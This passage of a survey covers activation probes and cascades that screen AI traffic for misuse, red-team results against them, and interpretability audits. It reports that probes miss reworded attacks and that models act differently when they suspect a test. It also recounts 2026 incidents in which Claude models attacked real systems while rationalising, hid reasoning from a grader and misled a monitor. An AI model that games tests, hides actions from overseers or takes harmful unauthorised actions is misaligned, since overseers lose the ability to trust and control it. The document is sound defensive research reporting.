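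Taking a maximum produces more false alarms on longer prompts, just as repeated readings do for agents. If each harmless ten-token stretch independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a 10,000-token prompt and 63% for a million-token prompt.

The best way to combine information across tokens also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, the plain mean, and a method that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. They suggest these methods did well because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. By contrast, a request for help with an attack may take up only one sentence of a very long prompt.

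### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of prompts, including some padded with code to nearly a million tokens. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations don't fit in the memory of the processors used for training.

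The table compares four probes with a text monitor made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two probes are linear. The fourth, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average.

| | Mean | Moving average | Attention | Windowed attention | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
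| Long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Harmless cases flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security conversations of several turns | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

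The results on long prompts match the toy example. The mean misses nearly every attack, and attention without windows does little better. The moving average finds almost all of them, but it also flags more than one in eight harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Windowed attention avoids most of the missed attacks and most of the false alarms.

Combining scores over windows fixed the distribution shift caused by changes in length, but it did not help with disguised requests. For the automated red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded attack requests, and the researchers checked that the model's replies were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, only slightly fewer than the simple mean did. The text monitor missed about one in five, half as many as the probe.

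The high miss rates are partly due to the thresholds, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A more sensitive setting would have caught more attacks but interrupted more people. Some figures also rest on little data. The rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the selected probe's 11.48% probably means seven conversations out of 61.

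The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The two designs they kept also took maximum scores across tokens, and the later one performed about as well as windowed attention. Neither the designs from this search nor the researchers' own greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

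### Cascades

A false-positive rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, far too many for a probe that blocks users on its own. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to the text monitor.

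The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor on 40% of conversations this way worked as well as running it on all of them. Combining the probe with a weaker text monitor could also outperform either one alone, which suggests that their errors differ.

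A cascade can catch only the attacks that its first stage passes on. If a probe passes on 90% of attacks and the second monitor detects 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second monitor would raise that only to 90%, because it never receives the attacks that the probe scored as harmless. Operators can lower the probe's threshold to send more requests to the second stage, but this requires more computation.

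### Constitutional Classifiers++

In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that builds on this result to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as a classifier examines the request and the reply together.

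Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may open with a harmless question. Ordinary training penalises the probe for scoring that opening as harmless, so it learns to flag harmless openings.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the loss at each position t by how high the smoothed score z was there:

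weight at t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ)

The sum runs over all positions u, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2. The weights are then 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. Using the cross-entropy penalty, the loss for the exchange is:

| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Weights from the formula |
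|---|---|---|
| harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe now receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score, since it gave a high score when the harm appeared. A single high score in a harmless exchange is penalised much more than before. This matches how the system is used, where one alarm is enough to stop a reply. In tests on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the combination worked best.

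For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so a strong harmless score from the classifier can outweigh a weak harmful score from the probe. Keeping the probe's score is useful because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two text classifiers do. On its own, the probe was almost as robust as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

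Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that comes to:

| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Screened by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated to the classifier | 55,000 |
| Cleared after escalation | 54,500 |
| Flagged for refusal | 500 |

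If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have interrupted 110 times as many exchanges as the system did. The system used about 40 times less computation than running one full classifier on every exchange. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier would account for a factor of about 18, and using a newer, more efficient classifier would account for most of the rest.

### What the red-teamers found

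*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered bounties to people who found a single method that made Claude answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Refusals per million exchanges | High-risk vulnerabilities |
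|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One full classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

Attackers spent roughly 1,700 hours on the new system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack method got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The probe-based system therefore seems at least as robust as its predecessors, while using a small fraction of the compute. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, but two other systems in the paper's table refused less often.

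The data can't show that the new system is the most robust of the four. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for one full classifier, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The bounties, questions and protected models also changed between some of the tests.

The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts counts successful methods, so it is also not a miss rate. A method that works once may work for anyone who learns it, and the number of methods found depends on the attackers' skill. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that defeated the earlier two-stage system on every question, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

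### Finding the harm in a long session

Coding agents make screening harder, since a single session may mix hours of ordinary work with one harmful request. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one token to the next, so each score can reflect earlier parts of the session.

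To avoid the problem with whole-exchange labels, the study used a language model to divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk. The training set had about a million labelled chunks from 52,000 sessions. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harm within a session, while probes trained on a single label per session were slightly better at recognising which sessions contained harm.

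The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. They then compared the probe with several text monitors, including one that used the language model Kimi K3:

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

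The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but an operator who only wants to know which sessions to review would gain very little from using it instead at this setting. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe's lead on sessions is wider, at 80.2% to 64.9%. The probe also had the advantage of training on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

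Timing also matters for stopping an attack. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful chunk in 795 and raised none in 168. In these 963 sessions, about a third of the total, the agent might already have done some of the harmful work.

The probe performed worse on real traffic than on synthetic data, so testing only on synthetic sessions would have greatly overstated its performance. At the stricter setting, it caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions from the company's automated red-teaming but only 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment. It also flagged more harmless sessions in deployment than in the synthetic data.

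False alarms were much rarer on a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. The probe flagged 0.56% of them at the looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03% at the looser setting, although it judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. Text monitors also did better than the probe at low false-positive rates on standalone requests. The probe's advantage seems specific to the long sessions the researchers designed it for.

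Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% of all attempts to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of 88 harmful goals. Shade had attacked Beam without the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it. The result shows that the probe can stop attacks designed for another defence, which is an easier test than an attacker who can see the probe's alarms and try again.

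### Running a probe in a live service

Alfano and colleagues measured the delay that a probe adds on a large model by serving Beam on four graphics processors and holding back each token until its probe score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of those processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because five processors then did roughly the work of four.

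Khatri distinguishes inline probes, which can stop a reply, from asynchronous probes, which read copies of the activations from a queue. Operators can avoid making users wait by using an asynchronous probe, which only observes. If an inline probe's score is late, the operator has to choose between letting the reply continue partly unmonitored and interrupting the user because of a technical fault. Serving software also processes tokens from many users together and rearranges them at every step, so the probe's software must keep track of whose activations it is reading.

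A system can also use slightly more computation to get a better reading. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes adding an instruction after the user's message, reading the probe there, and then discarding the instruction before the model replies. The model reuses its stored computation for the conversation, so it only has to process the added words. Earlier research found that describing the monitoring task in such an instruction helped probes on unfamiliar data.

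### Later deployments and changing rules

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for newer models. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a trained classifier. The safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which developers do to secure their own work, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic also allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September.

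Changes like this make refusal rates hard to compare over time. If a company starts to allow a common kind of request, refusals fall even if the probe is no better at recognising harm. A flag can also lead to something other than a refusal. Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the user can see that this has happened, as thezvi explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A false alarm then gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the company can tolerate more false alarms.

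The same article quotes Anthropic's estimate that another safeguard, meant to limit help with developing frontier AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard could have changed the user's prompt or steered the model's activations without telling the user, and Anthropic withdrew it within 48 hours. The estimate does not include how many of the affected exchanges the safeguard would have identified correctly.

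### Harm that nobody notices

Production traffic is the best source of evidence on cost and refusals, because an operator can count both. It is a poor source on missed harm. Three very different situations would all produce the 500 refusals per million in Anthropic's trial (the other numbers are invented):

| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of harm caught | Share of refusals that are correct |
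|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 450 | 1% | 10% |
| 45,000 | 450 | 50 | 1% | 90% |

Reviewing the refused exchanges would reveal the second situation, since most of the refusals would be mistakes. It would not distinguish the first from the third, because those two differ only in the exchanges that the system let through.

An operator can review a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but the sample has to be very large, as it does when measuring very low false-positive rates. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the system misses fewer than about 300 harmful exchanges per million. If it catches 450 per million, it could still be missing 40% of the harmful exchanges. Reviewers also have to recognise harm, and a request that got past both a probe and a classifier may well get past them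 too.

Red-teaming supplies some of the missing evidence, because red-teamers know what they asked for and can tell whether they got it. A successful attack proves that users can get past the monitor. But red-teamers' attempts aren't a sample of real use, so researchers can't use them to estimate how many users have already done so.

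## Case studies from model audits and incident investigations

Before a release, developers test whether a model misbehaves, usually by placing it in invented scenarios where it could deceive someone or sabotage its work. Good behaviour in these scenarios is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently. It can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so auditors have started to look for this recognition in its activations.

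### Suspicion that a model doesn't write down

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the new model published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model often said it was probably being tested and behaved unusually well after saying so. Anthropic's researchers also compared checkpoints and found that internal features for fake or suspicious content responded more strongly to the audit scenarios as training went on. Some of the model's good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising that the scenarios were artificial.

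Developers have found evaluation awareness hard to prevent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that stated awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. Before a small training run, Hobbhahn's team filtered out examples that showed awareness, but awareness still rose during the run.

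More realistic tests help to some extent. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to recognize a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both models could tell tests from real use when asked.

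Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In some transcripts, the descriptions mentioned a test although the model had written nothing about one. These descriptions can be false, and an artificial-looking scenario could lead to a mention of a test even if the model had not recognised it as one. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment tests. It chose "Uncertain" to rate its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

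### Steering against evaluation awareness

Detecting suspicion doesn't establish that it changes what the model does. Auditors could compare the transcripts in which the model suspects a test with the others, but the two groups differ in other ways. The most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most tempting. Steering allows a fairer comparison, because the scenario stays the same:

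1. Take the difference of means between activations on texts that look like tests and on texts that look like real use.
2. Rerun the audit while subtracting this direction from the model's activations.
3. Rerun it again with random directions of similar strength, as a control.
4. Compare the rates of misbehaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios normally, 3% when steered with random directions, and 6% when steered to suppress evaluation awareness. About three points of the increase are then specific to the evaluation-awareness direction, and the original 2% was probably too low.

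When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. The company concluded that, even allowing for this, the model was at least as well aligned as its other recent models. This is one of the clearest examples of evidence from a model's internals affecting a judgement about its release. Without the experiment, Anthropic would have had to judge the model by its unusually good behaviour alone.

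The experiment can still produce a false positive or a false negative. A direction for "this looks like a test" may also encode general caution, and weakening that caution could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the steering may have been too weak. Auditors can check that the model writes fewer remarks about tests, but steering might remove those remarks without removing the model's internal representation of being tested.

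Test awareness may also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, found a linear direction for test awareness in open models and steered the models along it. The study notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests when it treats the situation as having no real consequences. In that case, suppressing awareness would make the model safer.

By April 2026, Anthropic was measuring and suppressing unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It was also looking for cases in training where the model thought about how its work would be graded without saying so. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which internal readings pointed to reasoning about how to hide actions from the grader, but the model's written reasoning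 contained none of it. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that it internally represented them as transgressive while taking them.

### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. For the audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for each of several internal states. The system card defines the scores as follows:

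| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The readings contain no sign of the state. |
| 2 to 5 | There are only faint signs of the state, or it appears without any link to the model's behaviour. |
| 6 to 10 | The readings tie the state to something specific that the model chose or did. |

Evaluation awareness here means that a model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

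The share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test could be higher than 43%, because a score of 2 to 5 can include suspicion that the judge didn't connect to a choice. It could also be lower, if the tools described suspicion that wasn't there. The transcripts come from an audit, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in ordinary use.

The system card's figures are taken from quotations in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence of awareness unclear. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change that awareness made to the model's behaviour. A high score means a judge connected suspicion to some choice, but that choice might have been to refuse something harmful, play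 along with a story or point out an odd detail.

In this invented example, three models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The last two columns show the misbehaviour rates an audit would find if each model suspected a test in 32% or 43% of transcripts.

| Misbehaviour when suspecting a test | Misbehaviour otherwise | Audit result at 32% | Audit result at 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
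| 0% | 4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 2% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

The first model looks safer as it gets better at recognising tests, but it still behaves badly 4% of the time in real use, which it doesn't mistake for a test. The third model looks more dangerous than it is. A developer that knows only the awareness rate can't tell which row describes its model or how to correct the audit.

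Anthropic is aiming for the middle row. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this *evaluation invariance*. Even a very perceptive model could have this property, so a rise from 36% to 43% would matter little if steering experiments found no effect on behaviour. Anthropic had published such experiments for earlier models, so cheema's request is reasonable.

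### Internal evidence in the 2026 incident investigations

Auditors worry that a model may behave well because it thinks the situation isn't real. In 2026, Anthropic investigated almost the reverse problem, after Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests in which they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The interpretability question was whether the models believed what they had been told.

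Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that view, acknowledging that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about belief based only on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

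The September investigators examined the activations with two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the *template lens*, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. If an activation resembles those that usually precede "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt even if it writes something confident. The T-lens gives only single words, so the investigators put more trust in a concept when both tools indicated it.

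They applied the tools to two models, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model of similar ability:

| Text examined | Internal sign | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's sentences calling the environment simulated | words of uncertainty (T-lens) | 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5's reasoning at actions where it mentioned a simulation | descriptions that call the environment real | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
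| Mythos 5's later answers that its actions were harmless | descriptions of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |
| The research model's answers that it wouldn't act against real targets, after which it carried on | descriptions of rationalisation | 10 of 210 answers (5%) |

For the last two rows, a signal counted only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five repeated descriptions.

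Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The evidence does seem weak. In the T-lens result, the control accounts for about 70% of the uncertain readings. Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation for the rationalisation signals. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued the task, so "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text.

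The 19% is more striking, but the descriptions may include judgements made by the tool. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. An autoencoder built from copies of Mythos 5 might infer from an activation what the model had just seen, then reach the same conclusion as a fresh copy. To separate this from doubt in the original model, researchers could count how often the descriptions use the word "real" for a simulated exercise.

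### Where the readings agreed with the transcripts

The stronger evidence about Mythos 5 came from experiments on its behaviour. Investigators edited what the model had seen and reran it from points in the transcript. When they added evidence that the environment was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model took the harmful step about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. The internal readings also suggest that the model stated more confidence than it had grounds for.

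Another experiment is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 secretly knew the target was real. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never took the original harmful route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the reruns. If the model had already been certain that the target was real, the added line should have changed its behavior less. Unresolved doubt that the model never wrote down, or never pursued, explains both results better than a concealed belief does.

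For the research model, the activation readings mostly agreed with the transcript. The model had reasoned at length about whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and its activations during this reasoning showed no sign that it secretly believed otherwise. The readings differed from the transcript at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. There, the descriptions of its activations consistently mentioned building reasons to continue.

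Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. This control is useful but may be very small. In the experiment with 210 continuing answers, the model said it wouldn't proceed and then stopped in only 15 others. If those 15 were the whole comparison, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal in them even if the true rate were the same as in the 210.

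Investigators had less to uncover in Claude Opus 4.7, the third model studied in depth, because it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked far less often when given cues that it lacked permission, which was better evidence of its motives than a hidden belief about whether the target was real could have been.

Doubts about a model's sincerity also matter for monitoring. A new chain-of-thought monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks, which can recognise an attack without determining whether the model believes it is real, would have blocked all three incidents.

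Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the replication can't show whether they would stop in a real one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports similar uncertainty about a separate incident in the British AI Security Institute's own tests. The institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

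### Changing priorities at the laboratories

Laboratories' research plans have moved towards this kind of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced what it called a pragmatic approach. The team would spend less effort on reverse-engineering networks completely and more on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. One of its examples was the steering of Sonnet 4.5, where researchers had used a simple technique to answer a question that mattered for a release.

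Anthropic's interpretability team has also revised its priorities, and Lindsey now considers monitoring activations more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. The Mythos 5 case adds a different reason for concern, since that model wrote out a great deal of reasoning and the reasoning misled the monitor.

By the pragmatic standard, steering was useful for Sonnet 4.5 because it gave Anthropic information that its ordinary tests couldn't. But in the September investigation, Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusions about recklessness and biased reasoning without the internal readings. The investigators trusted the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

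### Developers auditing their own models

These cases involve models that people use, and the incidents harmed outside parties. No researcher planted the behaviour, so the cases avoid the doubt that surrounds prompted lies and model organisms. But there are very few of them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, using text searches and reviews by Claude, and found four such incidents. The published evidence on hidden beliefs from model internals covers only two models.

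Incident investigations also lack a known correct answer, unlike audits where researchers plant a secret and can count how often a probe misses it. The September investigators found signs of doubt at 19% of the relevant actions, but nobody could say whether the true figure was zero, 100%, or somewhere in between. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it might be, because investigators chose which points to examine after reading the transcripts, and language models graded many of the results.

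Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute Anthropic's interpretation of the text, but repeating the internal readings requires access to the model's weights. The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR's pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was much narrower, covering the model's ability to do AI research and relying on API access and information from Anthropic. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

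Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" still applies to the newest model, but objects to Anthropic's judgement on a separate threshold for automated AI research.

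A developer could run the same pipeline on real conversations to make the readings easier to judge. If a large share of those conversations scored high for evaluation awareness, either the tools are raising false alarms or the model often mistakes real conversations for tests. The developer could help distinguish these explanations by asking the model directly in some of the conversations and steering it in others.
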